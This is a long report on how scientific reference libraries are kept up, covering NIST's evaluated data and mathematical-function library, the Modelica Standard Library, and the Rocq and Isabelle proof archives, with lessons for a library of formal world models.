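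The evaluator collects the published values of a quantity, judges how far to trust each one, chooses or combines them, records the reasons, and revises the result when better work appears. The judging is the hardest part. Kramida (2023), in *Evaluation of Uncertainties in Atomic Data on Spectral Lines and Transition Probabilities*, illustrates this with the gravitational constant. Leaving out the units, the internationally recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015, and an undergraduate experiment gives 6.690 ± 0.003. The usual way to combine two measurements is a weighted mean:

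mean = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / (w₁ + w₂), with wᵢ = 1/uᵢ²

Here vᵢ is a measured value and uᵢ is its stated uncertainty. The recommended value's uncertainty is 20 times smaller than the student's, so it gets 400 times the weight, and the mean comes to 6.67434. But the two values differ by five times the student's stated uncertainty, which suggests that the student missed a source of error. A common formula that allows for such disagreement gives the mean an uncertainty of 0.011, more than 70 times that of the recommended value alone, which is based on decades of measurements.

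The solution is to give the student's value some "dark uncertainty", an allowance for errors that the experimenter did not report. With a dark uncertainty of 0.016 on that value and none on the other, the mean returns to 6.67430 ± 0.00015, but someone still has to know which experiment needs the allowance.

With atoms there is a useful cross-check. An atom emits light when it drops from one energy level to a lower one, and the wavenumber of that light (the number of waves per centimetre) equals the difference between the two levels. Adding the wavenumber to the lower level should therefore give the same upper level every time. Kramida lists four lines of zirconium that share an upper level:

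| Lower level | Measured wavenumber | Upper level this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 11016.6440 | 14473.2603 ± 0.0015 | 25489.9043 |
| 10885.3362 | 14604.5628 ± 0.0015 | 25489.8990 |
| 4186.0080 | 21303.8870 ± 0.0026 | 25489.8950 |
| 0 | 25489.8915 ± 0.0025 | 25489.8915 |

The results differ by up to 0.0128, about five times the largest uncertainty stated for any of the lines. An evaluator could increase all the uncertainties until the lines agreed, but Kramida warns that doing this blindly leaves the physical errors in place and may make them worse. In a similar case involving oxygen, statistics helped to locate the problem, and physical analysis showed that the outlying value came from a measurement that had ignored part of the spectral line.

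Calculated values can be even more misleading. Physicists have two ways to compute the probability that an atom makes a given transition, and the results would agree exactly if their description of the atom were perfect. Kramida points out that too often the two results agree and both are wrong, yet many take close agreement as a sign of accuracy. Most papers on transition probabilities are now theoretical, and 90 per cent state no uncertainties. Around 500 new papers on atomic spectroscopy appear each year.

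### Copyright and fees under the 1968 Act

The Standard Reference Data Act of 1968 directs the Secretary of Commerce to provide or arrange for the collection, critical evaluation and publication of reference data. Originally it covered only the measurable physical and chemical properties of substances "of known composition and structure". A 2017 amendment added biological properties, certain digital data objects, and the "engineering properties or performance characteristics of a system", which would probably include the maximum flow of a pump.

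The Act lets NIST set prices that reflect its costs, including the cost of evaluation. In 2022 NIST offered 49 free databases and 14 paid ones. The paid ones include the Mass Spectral Library, which chemists use to identify unknown substances. Distributors sell it to instrument makers, who build it into their software. The income goes to the NIST group that extends the library. Like buyers of OpenSSL's support contracts, the instrument makers have a reason to pay because they get something that improves their own products.

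NIST can also claim copyright in reference data, although work by US government employees normally has no copyright in the United States. Hanisch explains this as a protection against tampering. Some of the databases describe refrigerants, which can be flammable, so an altered copy could be dangerous. But the notice in NIST's *Public Law*, a page that the agency no longer updates, forbids copying any of its reference data without permission, so a successor would have to ask NIST before taking over. Anyone can continue an openly licensed library if its steward gives up.

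NIST has also had to maintain the reference-data label. Kaiser and Hanisch's *Technical Review of NIST’s Free Standard Reference Data Products* describes an internal review of the 75 free products that then carried the label. For the review, NIST wrote guidelines for critical evaluation and checked every product against them.

### From hand-calculated tables to an online library

Special functions are those that turn up so often in science that mathematicians have named them. Bessel functions, for example, describe how a drumhead vibrates. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, a Depression-era relief agency, began employing people in New York to calculate tables of such functions by hand. *87 Years of Mathematical Functions at NIST* (Boisvert, 2025) traces the work from the tables of the 1930s to NIST's present website.

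Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun turned this work into the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which the agency published in 1964. About half of its 1,046 pages were numerical tables. Schneider, Miller and Saunders (2018) write in *NIST’s Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* that the formulas were included to make the tables easier to use, but were what kept the book popular. The book also standardised definitions and notation, which a measurement agency is well placed to do. Researchers were still citing it more than 2,000 times a year in the late 1990s, although the agency had only ever corrected errors in it and had stopped doing so in 1972.

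NIST began work on a successor in 1998 and released the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) in 2010. It has 36 chapters, three on methods and 33 on classes of functions. NIST's own budget and a grant from the US National Science Foundation helped to pay for it. Twenty-nine outside experts wrote the material under contract, and others, called validators, checked the technical content of each chapter. NIST staff edited the text and built the website, including a search engine that recognises mathematical notation. Frank Olver, the mathematics editor, reports in the DLMF's *Mathematical Introduction* that some chapters went through nine drafts before the authors, validators and editors were all satisfied.

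The work exposed an error that had survived for more than 40 years. When the developers plotted certain zeros of Bessel functions, the points fell on the opposite side of a set of curves from where the 1964 handbook showed them. The handbook, one of the most widely used reference books in science, had copied the diagram from a 1954 paper by Olver himself.

Olver also writes in his introduction that for every equation the DLMF gives either a reference to a proof or the steps for constructing one. But Boisvert and Dienstfrey (2025) acknowledge in *Applied and Computational Mathematics Division, Summary of Activities for Fiscal Year 2024* that this information was missing in some cases. By the end of 2024 the staff had checked two chapters for such gaps and were working through about a dozen others. Mathlib can't have this gap, because Lean's kernel won't accept a theorem without a proof.

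Readers report possible errors in the DLMF, and the editors correct the ones they confirm and list every correction by version. Staff propose each change as a pull request, other members of the project review it, and the editorial team discusses it at a weekly meeting before it goes into a quarterly release. An equation keeps its number and web address permanently, so a citation from 2010 still leads to the right formula. Since 2020 the editors have been able to give new equations intermediate numbers instead of renumbering the ones that follow. They added 393 equations in 18 months.

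New and revised chapters take much longer. In early 2018 Schneider and colleagues reported that work was under way on revised chapters on orthogonal polynomials and Painlevé transcendents, and on a new chapter on orthogonal polynomials of several variables. An outside validator finished checking the revised chapter on orthogonal polynomials in May 2022, NIST finished its internal check in October 2023, and the chapter came out in March 2024 after a final outside check. At the end of 2024 the other two chapters were still drafts waiting for outside review.

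The DLMF team is small for a resource that had 494,000 users in 2024. Boisvert and Dienstfrey name 12 people, five of them at universities and institutes elsewhere, but don't say how much time each one spends on it. The general editor, Barry Schneider, died in July 2024, nine months after one of the associate editors died. Four mathematicians have since agreed to look after individual chapters as associate editors. DLMF's *About the Project* lists another release on 15 March 2025, three months after the previous one. There seem to be no public staffing figures for 2025 or 2026, but in mid-2026 the web page of the NIST division responsible, *Applied and Computational Mathematics Division*, still presented the library as an example of the division's work.

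### The closure of the Atomic Spectroscopy Group

Every element emits and absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths, so scientists can identify the elements in a star or a fusion reactor from its light. NIST's Atomic Spectra Database has more than 300,000 of these spectral lines, from about 1,100 atoms and ions. Its users work in fields including astronomy, medicine and chip manufacturing, and in 2025 they made about 70,000 searches a month. The agency's first scientific paper, in 1904, was about atomic spectra, and by 2025 its Atomic Spectroscopy Group had been measuring and evaluating them for about 120 years.

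In March 2025 Yuri Ralchenko, the leader of NIST's Atomic Spectroscopy Group, told colleagues in an email that NIST was shutting the group down. Physics Today's *Scientists scramble to save threatened federal research databases* (2025) reports that this came ahead of possible staff cuts across the Department of Commerce. The group had six technical staff. Hundreds of supportive emails arrived, and almost 5,600 people signed a petition, but NIST closed the group that spring. Ralchenko (2026), in *Triumphs, Twilight and Resurgence of the NIST Atomic Spectroscopy Group*, attributes the decision to an apparent change in NIST's research priorities.

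The 1968 Act directs the Secretary of Commerce to provide reference data, but it doesn't mention atomic spectra or require NIST to keep any particular group. NIST could presumably stop evaluating a whole subject and still comply.

By early summer the University of Maryland had agreed to employ the staff through a partnership with NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The database stayed available on NIST's website but no longer received updates. The team hoped to launch a copy at Goddard by the end of 2025. In an article accepted that December, Ralchenko still described the move as an intention. *End of Atomic Spectroscopy at NIST*, the abstract of a conference talk by Kramida and Ralchenko, also lists it among future plans.

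The evaluation work suffered more than the files did. Ralchenko told Physics Today that the laboratory would need a year and a half to become fully operational again, and that the team would produce no new results during the move. One spectrometer had arrived by late 2025, and a much larger machine for studying highly charged ions was due to follow in 2026. A spectrograph more than ten metres long is too big and delicate to move, and Ralchenko fears that science may lose it and several other instruments. NASA now pays for the work, so the group will give priority to atoms and ions that matter to astronomers. A chip manufacturer that relied on the old group may wait longer for data.

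The NIST group lasted 120 years, longer than most companies and nearly every research grant, so its closure does not show that agencies make poor stewards. NIST paid its evaluators and gave them time to learn a very slow craft, which few other institutions would have done. But the group closed within months of the email, which is usually too little time to move a laboratory or train a new evaluator.

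The rescue did not reduce the group's dependence on the federal government either. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 proposed cuts to NASA's science programmes too. Something similar happened to an index of sediment cores from lakes and seabeds. It was one of at least 25 databases and products that the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, decided to retire in the spring of 2025. A team at Columbia University took over a copy of the index, but the National Science Foundation funds that team. Ralph Keeling, who continues his father's record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, told Physics Today that private philanthropy could replace only a fraction of such federal work.

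Fees might have given the group a second source of income, and the Act would have allowed NIST to charge for the database. If the group's six staff cost $1.5 million a year (an invented figure), their cost would come to less than $2 per search. But even a small fee would put off students and anyone whose software looks up thousands of spectral lines automatically.

The group was short of expertise as well as money. Evaluators have to understand both the experiments and the theory, and Ralchenko writes that this expertise is becoming rarer. He calls the rate at which the group produced evaluations "far from satisfactory". Its oldest member, Joseph Reader, was still part of the group when he died in 2025 at 90.

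### Whether the same methods would work for models

Some of the work on a library of formal models would be much like NIST's. For example, the tank model depends on the pump's maximum flow. An evaluator could collect the manufacturer's tests and independent measurements, decide which to trust, and publish a value with its uncertainty. Every model with the same pump could then use that value.

Proof writers would need to treat the uncertainty carefully. Suppose the evaluator reports a maximum flow of 2.8 ± 0.1 litres a second, with 0.1 being one standard deviation, and the tank proof assumes at most 3 litres a second. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 2.3 per cent chance that the true maximum is higher and the proof doesn't apply. The proof would also work with a limit of 3.3 litres a second, since the pump would add only 33 litres between readings and the open drain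 would still lower the level. That limit is five standard deviations above the estimate, so on the same assumption the chance of exceeding it is about one in 3.5 million. But the zirconium lines differed by far more than their stated uncertainties, so it would be unwise to believe a figure like one in 3.5 million without a separate reason.

Even a perfect value for the flow would not show that the model is complete. If the tank has no lid, rain gets in, and work on the pump will not reveal this. Atomic data are easier in this respect, because all zirconium atoms of the same isotope have the same energy levels. The original Act's condition of known composition and structure suits an atom, but it would exclude a road junction, where the traffic changes from year to year and nobody has a full list of what might drive through. The 2017 amendment adds the performance of systems without repeating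 that condition, but such systems are still just as hard to evaluate.

Combining models creates further work, because two models that are each accurate may rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, a pump model may be built for clean water while a pipe model allows for sand. An evaluator who checks one value at a time would miss this conflict, and a library of 100 separately evaluated models has 4,950 possible pairs.

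NIST has some experience with models. REFPROP, its database of fluid properties, calculates values from equations fitted to measurements. The Atomic Spectroscopy Group also spent decades leading an international effort to test computer codes that simulate plasmas. At a workshop in 2023, more than a dozen groups submitted calculations for gold at the same temperature and density, so that the organisers could compare the share of atoms each code predicted at each electric charge. A library could test rival models of a power grid in the same way. If the results differ, at least one model must be wrong, but models that agree may still share a mistake, as Kramida found with the two ways of calculating a transition probability. Reviewers would therefore also need measurements from real grids, including some taken when something went wrong.

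## The Modelica Association and its standard library

The Modelica Standard Library is a large, shared collection of free component models for electrical, mechanical, magnetic, thermal and fluid systems. Engineers connect these components to simulate machines and buildings before they are built. Universities and competing companies maintain the library through the nonprofit Modelica Association. The components come without proofs, but their maintainers have corrected and tested shared models for more than 25 years.

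### How components fit together

Modelica is a language for describing physical systems with equations. Its model of a resistor has two connectors, p and n, where other components can attach. Each connector has a voltage and a current, and current flowing into the component counts as positive. Four equations describe the resistor:

v = vₚ − vₙ

i = iₚ

iₚ + iₙ = 0

v = R·i

The first two equations define the voltage across the resistor and the current through it. The third states that the current flowing in at one end flows out at the other. The last is Ohm's law, where R is the resistance. The equations relate voltage and current without specifying which to calculate from the other, so if the rest of the circuit fixes one, the software solves for the other. An ordinary program would need separate code for the two cases.

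The resistor model has six unknowns and four equations. The other two equations come from its connections, so whoever wrote the model didn't need to know what the resistor would be connected to. Wherever connectors meet, their voltages are equal and their currents sum to zero, which gives one extra equation per connector. Suppose a 12-volt battery drives a 4-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor in series. The current leaving the first resistor enters the second, so the same current i flows through both, and 4i + 2i = 12. The current is therefore 2 amperes, and the voltage drops by 8 volts across the first resistor and 4 volts across the second.

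Other components follow the same pattern. The connector on a rotating shaft has an angle and a torque, and a heat connector has a temperature and a heat flow. A motor model has electrical connectors and a shaft connector, so one person's motor can drive another person's gearbox if both models use the library's connectors. Users can also combine separate libraries this way. XRG Simulation, a German company, announced a conference talk for September 2026 on combining its heating and cooling models with a free library from a US national laboratory.

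### The association and its projects

According to the Modelica Association's *Our Mission*, Hilding Elmqvist of the Swedish company Dynasim started the effort to design Modelica in September 1996, within a European research project. The developers of seven existing modelling languages took part, because engineers could not exchange models without a common format. A first description of the language appeared a year later, after eight three-day meetings. It took 19 such meetings to reach the December 1999 version, the first used for real applications.

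The Modelica Association, a nonprofit with its seat in Linköping, Sweden, owns the rights to the language and the library. It has 131 individual and 32 organisational members. The organisations include BMW, Boeing, Bosch, several university institutes and makers of rival simulation tools, such as Dassault Systèmes, Siemens and Wolfram MathCore. An individual pays €20 a year and must have contributed to the association's work before joining. An organisation's fee depends on its number of employees, and the bylaws cap it at €20,000.

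Each member has one vote in the Assembly, the association's highest body, so Boeing's vote counts the same as a single engineer's. A large employer still has some advantage because its staff can join as individuals. At least eight individual members work for Dassault Systèmes, so if they all side with their employer, the company has at least nine of the 163 votes, including its own. Most decisions require a simple majority, but changing the bylaws, registering a new project or spending the association's money on a project requires two thirds.

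Each technical project sets its own rules and must find its own money and staff. To use the association's name, it must publish its results under an open-source licence. Separate projects maintain the language, the standard library and the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard format for packaging a simulation model so that another program can run it. The package may contain compiled code, so a battery supplier can give a carmaker a working model without revealing the equations. That makes companies more willing to share, but it would be a problem for safety reviewers, who could run the model without being able to inspect its assumptions.

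No single vendor owns the FMI standard. Under the rules of the FMI Project (2016), only organisations can join, and those on the steering committee decide on new features and releases with one vote each. They don't have to be members of the Modelica Association. By August 2026 the Modelica Association (2026) listed 286 tools that support the standard, up from 260 the previous December. Bosch, Siemens, Synopsys and other companies supply engineers to its working groups.

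Membership is less representative of where the users are. In the December 2025 newsletter, the association's chair, Dirk Zimmer, acknowledged that China has very many Modelica users but little presence in the association, which leaves much of the work there fragmented (Modelica Association, 2025). To help address this, the association had made Rui Gao, the chief technology officer of a Chinese simulation company, its new board secretary.

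### From a bug report to a release

The latest version of the library, 4.1.0, corrected a pipe-fitting model that gave the wrong pressure loss when the loss was proportional to the flow. A correction like this usually starts with a report on GitHub, the website that hosts the project's files. The Modelica Association's *Version Management* describes the next steps. The contributor copies the library, makes the change and opens a pull request. Outsiders must first sign a standard agreement with the association. Project members then discuss the change and may ask for revisions before they merge it. Some parts of the library have their own named officers, usually specialists in the subject.

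New features go into the main development version. A separate maintenance version takes only repairs to the latest release, such as a corrected equation or unit. A repair may not add a new public name, because a model that used the name wouldn't open in a slightly older copy of the same release. Tool vendors can ship the maintenance version whenever they like, so their customers may get a repair long before the next official release.

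The most important tests run the library's example models in a simulation tool and compare the resulting curves with stored reference results. Running the tests in one tool isn't enough, because a model written in a common language may still not work the same way in every tool. Asghar, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) built a framework that runs the same model in several tools, or in several versions of one tool, and compares the results.

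Two curves can differ even when nothing is wrong. Francesco Casella of the Politecnico di Milano, who leads the library project, explained in the GitHub discussion *Define a verificationExperiment annotation for experiments meant to compare results* (2024) that the same tool can give slightly different numbers on different computers. In chaotic systems, such as some pendulums, small differences grow until the curves no longer match. File size also limits the tests. One example, a V6 engine, is meant to run for 3 seconds of simulated time, but the tests stop it after 1.01 seconds because the full results take up about 300 megabytes.

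Casella proposed giving models a second set of simulation settings only for tests, and thought that perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of cases would need them. Developers at two tool vendors objected. Christoff Bürger of Dassault Systèmes thought the language already had everything the testers needed. Henrik Tidefelt of Wolfram worried that testers would no longer notice when a model's normal settings were too imprecise. Casella replied that library developers should make this choice, not vendors, and that the project lacked the resources to build a separate test library of more than 500 cases. The issue had 67 comments and was still open.

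Most disagreements about the library seem to proceed like this one, by argument among people who know the subject. The association can also hold a six-working-day electronic vote of all members on the final draft of a specification or library.

Official releases have been infrequent. The dates in the table come from the Modelica Association's *Comparison Summary*, the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, and Wolfram's *Version 4.1.0* (2025).

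| Version | Date | Time since previous release | Issues and pull requests closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.3 | January 2019 | 2 years 9 months | 346 |
| 4.0.0 | June 2020 | 1 year 4 months | 649 |
| 4.1.0 | April 2025 | 4 years 10 months | 560 |

Version 4.1.0 was still the newest in June 2026, according to the Modelica Association's *impact libraries*. Ecosyste.ms counted 7,485 commits by 111 people up to April 2025, and the busiest contributor made only about 16 per cent of them. The library is therefore much less dependent on one person than XZ Utils was. But activity has fallen. Open Hub, which tracks open-source projects, found 15 contributors and 113 commits in the year to May 2025, down from 27 contributors and 297 commits the year before. Some of the fall may reflect the end of work on 4.1.0. Between May 2025 and March 2026, open issues also rose from 308 to 347 and open pull requests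 from 67 to 109.

### Who pays for the work

Membership fees can't cover much of it. If all 32 organisations paid the maximum, their fees would total €640,000 a year, but many are small companies or university institutes. If they paid an average of €5,000 each (an invented figure), the total including individual members' fees would be about €163,000 a year, enough to pay one or two engineers if the association had no other costs.

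Most support for the association comes as people's time. Dassault Systèmes employs the leader of the language project, Wolfram the deputy leader, and Bosch the leader of the FMI project. The library project depends more on universities, which employ both its leader and deputy leader. LTX Simulation, a small company in Munich, runs the association's office and hosts the library's test reports. Consultants and other individuals also contribute, presumably often without pay.

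Research grants have paid for some of the larger additions. The Modelica Association's *Contact* notice for a sublibrary on the magnetic fields of electric machines credits a European joint undertaking and an Austrian research agency with funding the research behind version 2.0.0. Grants like these help create a model, but they have usually ended by the time a user finds a mistake in it. The association can pay for specific work itself if two thirds of the votes in the Assembly support it, though its income limits how often it could.

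A change of licence has made it easier for companies to take part. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.UsersGuide* for version 3.2 lists the association's own Modelica License 2 as the library's licence. With version 3.2.3 the association moved to the 3-clause BSD licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the files if they keep the copyright notice and disclaimer. Many companies' lawyers already know this licence, which was probably a large part of its appeal. By 2016 the FMI Project had simplified its own terms with large companies in mind.

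The BSD licence gives members and non-members the same rights, so the library is not a club good, and the association has no special permission to sell. The separate consortium that develops the free simulation tool OpenModelica does have one. According to OpenModelica's *Open Source Modelica Consortium*, the consortium's paying members may combine the tool with their own proprietary code on terms that other users don't get.

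### Why competitors share the basics

A simulation tool is hard to sell without components, but few customers would choose a tool for its better resistor model. Each vendor therefore ships the same free library and competes on software speed, support and specialist models. Customers also want to be able to move their models between tools. A vendor that abandoned the common library would save a little staff time but lose access to everything other people had built on it.

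The common library also gives specialist libraries a larger market. The German Aerospace Center sells a library of vehicle powertrains, and in August 2026 another company's tool added support for it. Modelon's *MBL Version 7.0* describes a commercial library that builds on version 4.1.0 of the common library. This larger market may be why companies keep contributing to a library that their rivals can download for free.

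Vendors have much less reason to share models that customers would pay for. In 2026 Modelon launched a library for designing data-centre cooling, with models of chillers, pumps and server racks, available only in its own tool. A good free alternative would compete with that product, so Modelon is unlikely to help write one. The standard library is likely to stay strongest in the basics, where contributors lose little by giving their work away.

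Public institutions fill some of the gaps. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Modelica Buildings Library 13.0.0, 12.1.1 and 11.1.1 released* (2026) announced three versions of a free library for buildings and their energy systems. The laboratory had tested the newest version in four tools. This is a serious commitment to upkeep, but it depends on a US national laboratory's budget and priorities, and these can change quickly, as NIST's atomic spectroscopists found. In process engineering, the company TLK Energy reported in the association's December 2025 newsletter that academic prototypes and industrial pilots had rarely connected, and that many had faded before a community could form.

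The library's scope is also much narrower than guaranteed-safe AI would need. It covers engineered components, whereas the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would include other road users and the human body. Vendors need a free model of a resistor to sell their tools, but they might not need a free model of a pedestrian.

### What the tests can't establish

The reference results are themselves simulations, so a mistake already in the library when someone recorded them will pass every later test. The Modelica Association's *Release of Modelica Standard Library Version 4.1.0* (2025) reports 26 corrected bugs, and the association's *Modelica.UsersGuide.ReleaseNotes.Version 4 1 0* describes them as errors that could lead to wrong simulation results. Anyone who relied on the official release may have had these bugs for nearly five years.

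Proofs would have caught some of these errors. One was in a function that was supposed to calculate the derivative of the partial pressure of steam, and an attempt to prove that it did would have failed. Another was a wrong value for a grade of magnetic steel, which no proof assistant could have found. Someone had to compare the number with a reliable source, which is the kind of work NIST's evaluators do.

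A simulation also covers only one case at a time. If the water tank from earlier starts at 949 litres with the pump running at 3 litres a second, a simulation shows the level peaking at 979 litres. The proof covered every starting level below 950 litres and every way the pump's flow could vary between 0 and 3. No finite number of simulations can cover all of these without a further argument about the cases in between. Casella notes that results are often off by 1 per cent or more, because the model simplifies the system and its parameters are uncertain. With an error of that size, a simulated peak of 995 litres could mean a real overflow.

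Each component is valid only under certain physical assumptions. Version 4.1.0 added a transmission line that loses no energy and a shaft coupling that never bends. The equation v = R·i is a simplification too. In the circuit with the 12-volt battery, the 2-ohm resistor gives off 8 watts of heat. A real resistor rated for a quarter of a watt would soon burn out at that power, but the one in the model still follows Ohm's law.

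The library can enforce some of its assumptions. Version 4.1.0 added a check that an open tank isn't empty, because the model's energy equation fails without liquid. The check catches a problem only in simulations where the tank runs dry, and it exists only because a developer thought to add it. A safety proof would need the resistor's power limit to be part of the model, and would have to show that the circuit never exceeds it.

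## How universities sustain Rocq, Isabelle and HOL

Universities and public research institutes developed most of the older libraries that, unlike the Modelica library, contain proofs. These libraries were built around the Rocq, Isabelle and HOL families of proof assistants. All three families date from the 1980s and have received little money from their users. Isabelle's two senior professors have now retired, and in 2025 its developers did not know who would pay for its servers.

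### What people prove with them

Rocq, known as Coq until March 2025, comes from Inria, the French national research institute for digital science. The Rocq development team's *coq-core* lists typical uses, including teaching, programming-language work such as the CompCert compiler, and large mathematical proofs such as that of the Feit-Thompson theorem about finite groups.

Lawrence Paulson began Isabelle at Cambridge in 1986, and Tobias Nipkow's group at the Technical University of Munich became the second centre of its development. Isabelle has a large library of mathematics and is also used for the proofs about the seL4 operating-system kernel. Eberl's 2025 talk *The Archive of Formal Proofs* compares the systems on a well-known list of 100 theorems. Isabelle's users had proved 92, HOL Light's 89, Lean's 82 and Rocq's 79.

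HOL started in Mike Gordon's group at Cambridge as a tool for verifying hardware. Its two main descendants are HOL4, in which researchers built a verified compiler called CakeML, and HOL Light, which has long been used to verify computer arithmetic. Few people contribute to more than one proof assistant, so a group that loses its experts can't easily replace them with people who work on another.

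### Inria's researchers and engineers

French academic institutions, above all Inria, paid for almost all of Coq's development for many years, according to the Rocq Consortium's *Sustaining the evolution of Coq while giving a voice to stakeholders*. Much of this support comes as permanent jobs. In March 2019 Inria counted 13 people in one of its Coq teams: eight researchers and academics, four PhD students and one permanent engineer, who had joined full time in 2015. The team had previously had as many as ten PhD students, but its permanent research staff had hardly changed since then.

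Twelve long-standing contributors make up Rocq's core team, which governs the project and chooses its own new members. Under the Rocq Prover's *Rocq Governance* of June 2026, the team elects a leader every year, currently Matthieu Sozeau of Inria. If nobody else stands, the leader stays on. Membership is voluntary, but employers pay for much of the time that people like Sozeau spend on Rocq. Ten people maintain the kernel and the code closest to it, according to the Rocq Prover's *Rocq Team*.

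The author list published with *Rocq 9.2.0* (Herbelin, Pédrot and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of who employs Rocq's contributors. Of the 29 people listed, 11 name an employer. Four are at Inria and two at other French institutions. The rest are at a Swiss university, three companies and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. The list probably includes people who last contributed years ago, so it is weak evidence of who does the work today.

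Inria's support has not been enough. At a workshop, the Coq Development Team (2018) reported a shortage of manpower and proposed a consortium that could receive money and hire engineers. Companies could join, and academics could write a support contract into their grant applications. In return, members and subscribers get help with bugs and decide where some of the engineering time goes. The consortium's website doesn't list how much it has raised and still describes Inria as the main institution behind Rocq, so outside money probably supplements Inria's support.

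### Rocq's packages and its new name

The core team has reduced the amount of code it maintains. With version 9.0 in March 2025, it moved most of the standard library out of the main project and invited new maintainers to help with it, according to the Rocq Prover's *Rocq Changelog*. It had also stopped prioritising CoqIDE, an editor for writing proofs, and the Coq core team's *Call for volunteer maintainers of CoqIDE* offered the editor to anyone willing to take it over. Coq-community, a volunteer organisation, passes packages whose authors have moved on to new maintainers if anyone volunteers. This leaves paid developers more time for the kernel, but a dull package that many people need may be left without a maintainer.

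Rocq's users have written far more than the core team could maintain. Eberl describes the collection of all Rocq packages as much bigger than Isabelle's archive, but scattered, full of duplication and not mutually compatible. The Rocq Platform makes part of this collection usable by releasing sets of packages that work together. Users can stay on an older set. For example, one release listed in the Rocq Prover's *All Releases* offered the same version of Coq with packages from February 2021, September 2021 or January 2022.

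A library of formal models could use the same method. A company that had based a safety case on the 2021 models could keep using them while it checked the new ones. It would also keep any errors that others had since corrected, unless someone warned it about them.

Assembling these sets takes time. In announcing the Platform for version 9.0, Sylvain, in *Rocq platform release 9.0*, thanked everyone for their patience.

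The new name brought more work of this kind. Casanueva Artís, Falleri and colleagues (2023) had asked users about renaming in a February 2022 survey, three years before the change. The old name is awkward in English, but years of scripts and teaching materials used commands such as coqc, so the developers ship extra programs that keep the old commands working. The consortium's website still uses both names. Nobody seems to have added up the hours spent on the change, which reduced the limited time available for other work.

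### From submission to repair in the Archive of Formal Proofs

Isabelle comes with a core library of about 900,000 lines, which only about 15 active maintainers can change directly. Most new work goes into the Archive of Formal Proofs instead, which Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004. By 2025 it had 929 entries by 566 authors. At 5.3 million lines, it was nearly three times the size of Mathlib. Half of the entries have between 1,200 and 7,000 lines, and most are not used by any other entry.

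An author submits proof files to the Archive of Formal Proofs through a website, with an abstract and a list of topics. A server first checks that everything runs in the current release of Isabelle. The archive's *Entry Submission* forbids the command "sorry", which lets an author skip a proof, and an automatic checker looks for steps that are likely to break later.

One of the editors then claims the submission and nearly always referees it alone, which takes from a few days to several weeks. The work need not be new, and the editors don't promise that its approach is the best one. The editor looks for clear explanations, a result that isn't trivial, and definitions that match what the author claims to have formalized. Checking the definitions would matter most for a library of world models, but Eberl, an editor, acknowledges that the editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee even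 that they match the claim.

An accepted entry goes online immediately, and some authors value it as a publication. An editor, usually Klein, later adds it to the development version of the archive. This often breaks something because Isabelle has changed since the last release, but the problems are usually small and someone soon fixes them.

After that, every change to Isabelle or the archive triggers tests of all but the slowest entries. Anyone who breaks an entry has to fix it, usually within a week or two. By 2024 the tests often took one to two hours on a powerful server. Fabian Huch and Makarius Wenzel then wrote software to divide them among several machines, and testing the archive on eight machines takes about 45 minutes.

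Isabelle has a new release roughly every nine months. In the weeks before each one, the developers stop making large changes and get every entry in the archive working. They then publish a version of the archive that matches the release and keep the old versions available.

Officially, authors must maintain their entries or name someone else who will. The Isabelle team "does not have the resources to fully maintain the complete archive", according to the submission rules. Eberl thinks it is unrealistic to expect every author to keep up with Isabelle indefinitely, and in practice the people who change Isabelle do much of the repair. Old proofs depend heavily on this work. Projects outside the archive soon stop working unless a company or a large research group maintains them, as happened to Jeremy Avigad's proof of the prime number theorem, a famous result about how often primes occur.

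### The price of keeping everything running

The archive has about 660,000 lines for each of its eight editors, compared with about 63,000 for each of Mathlib's 30 or so maintainers. The archive manages with so few editors partly because they don't check whether a new entry fits in with the other 900.

As a result, a lot of material is in the wrong place. For example, someone who needs a general fact about polynomials proves it inside an entry about something else. The next author either imports that whole entry or proves the fact again. Facts about polynomials in several variables are now spread over half a dozen entries that import one another. Paulson is the main person who regularly moves such material to where it belongs. Eberl thinks the problem is bad, but not bad enough to get anyone else to fix it.

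The duty to repair also discourages people from improving Isabelle itself. If a change broke 2 per cent of the entries (an invented figure), its author would have to repair about 19 entries, mostly written by strangers.

In July 2026, for example, Stevens (2026) proposed a four-line correction in *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations*, because Isabelle sometimes printed an internal variable name that it could not read back in. He checked every use of the function in Isabelle and the archive, and adapted two further files in each. The whole archive built successfully, and he asked Wenzel how to proceed. Wenzel replied that he was personally responsible for that part of the system, but was busy elsewhere and several months behind with his mail. By late September a release candidate listed an improvement in how Isabelle printed such names, so the problem seems to have been solved in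 under twelve weeks.

Repairs to a library of physical models would often be harder than repairs to a proof archive. When a change to Isabelle breaks an archive entry, the theorem is normally still true and needs only a slightly different proof. But if someone corrects a pump's maximum flow from 3 litres a second to 7, the claim that the tank never overflows turns out to be false, and an engineer has to fit a larger drain or a different controller. The person who corrected the flow can't do that for every tank, so the archive's rule that whoever breaks something must fix it would penalise people for correcting errors.

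### After the retirements in Munich and Cambridge

In 2022 an analyst working for NASA asked which organisation published Isabelle. Gerwin Klein said that none did, and that the largest contributors were probably Cambridge, Munich and Makarius Wenzel. He suggested naming Munich on the analyst's form because it hosted the main repository.

That answer was soon out of date. In *An Isabelle Foundation?*, Paulson (2025) wrote to the other developers in January 2025 that he and Nipkow had recently retired and that Munich was withdrawing resources. He had heard suggestions that Isabelle would not survive much longer. The servers that tested the archive belonged to Nipkow's group, which according to Eberl would soon be dissolved. Wenzel, Isabelle's main engineer for many years, had no institution supporting him.

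Paulson wanted a foundation that could take money from companies and hire people. Amazon, which relies on Isabelle internally, had been pressing for one. One option was to set it up through the Linux Foundation, which would handle the administration and keep funders at a distance from developers. Wenzel and Huch preferred an independent body because they feared the Linux Foundation would dictate policies. Huch also didn't want money for military projects, and a representative of the Linux Foundation replied that Isabelle could exclude such projects.

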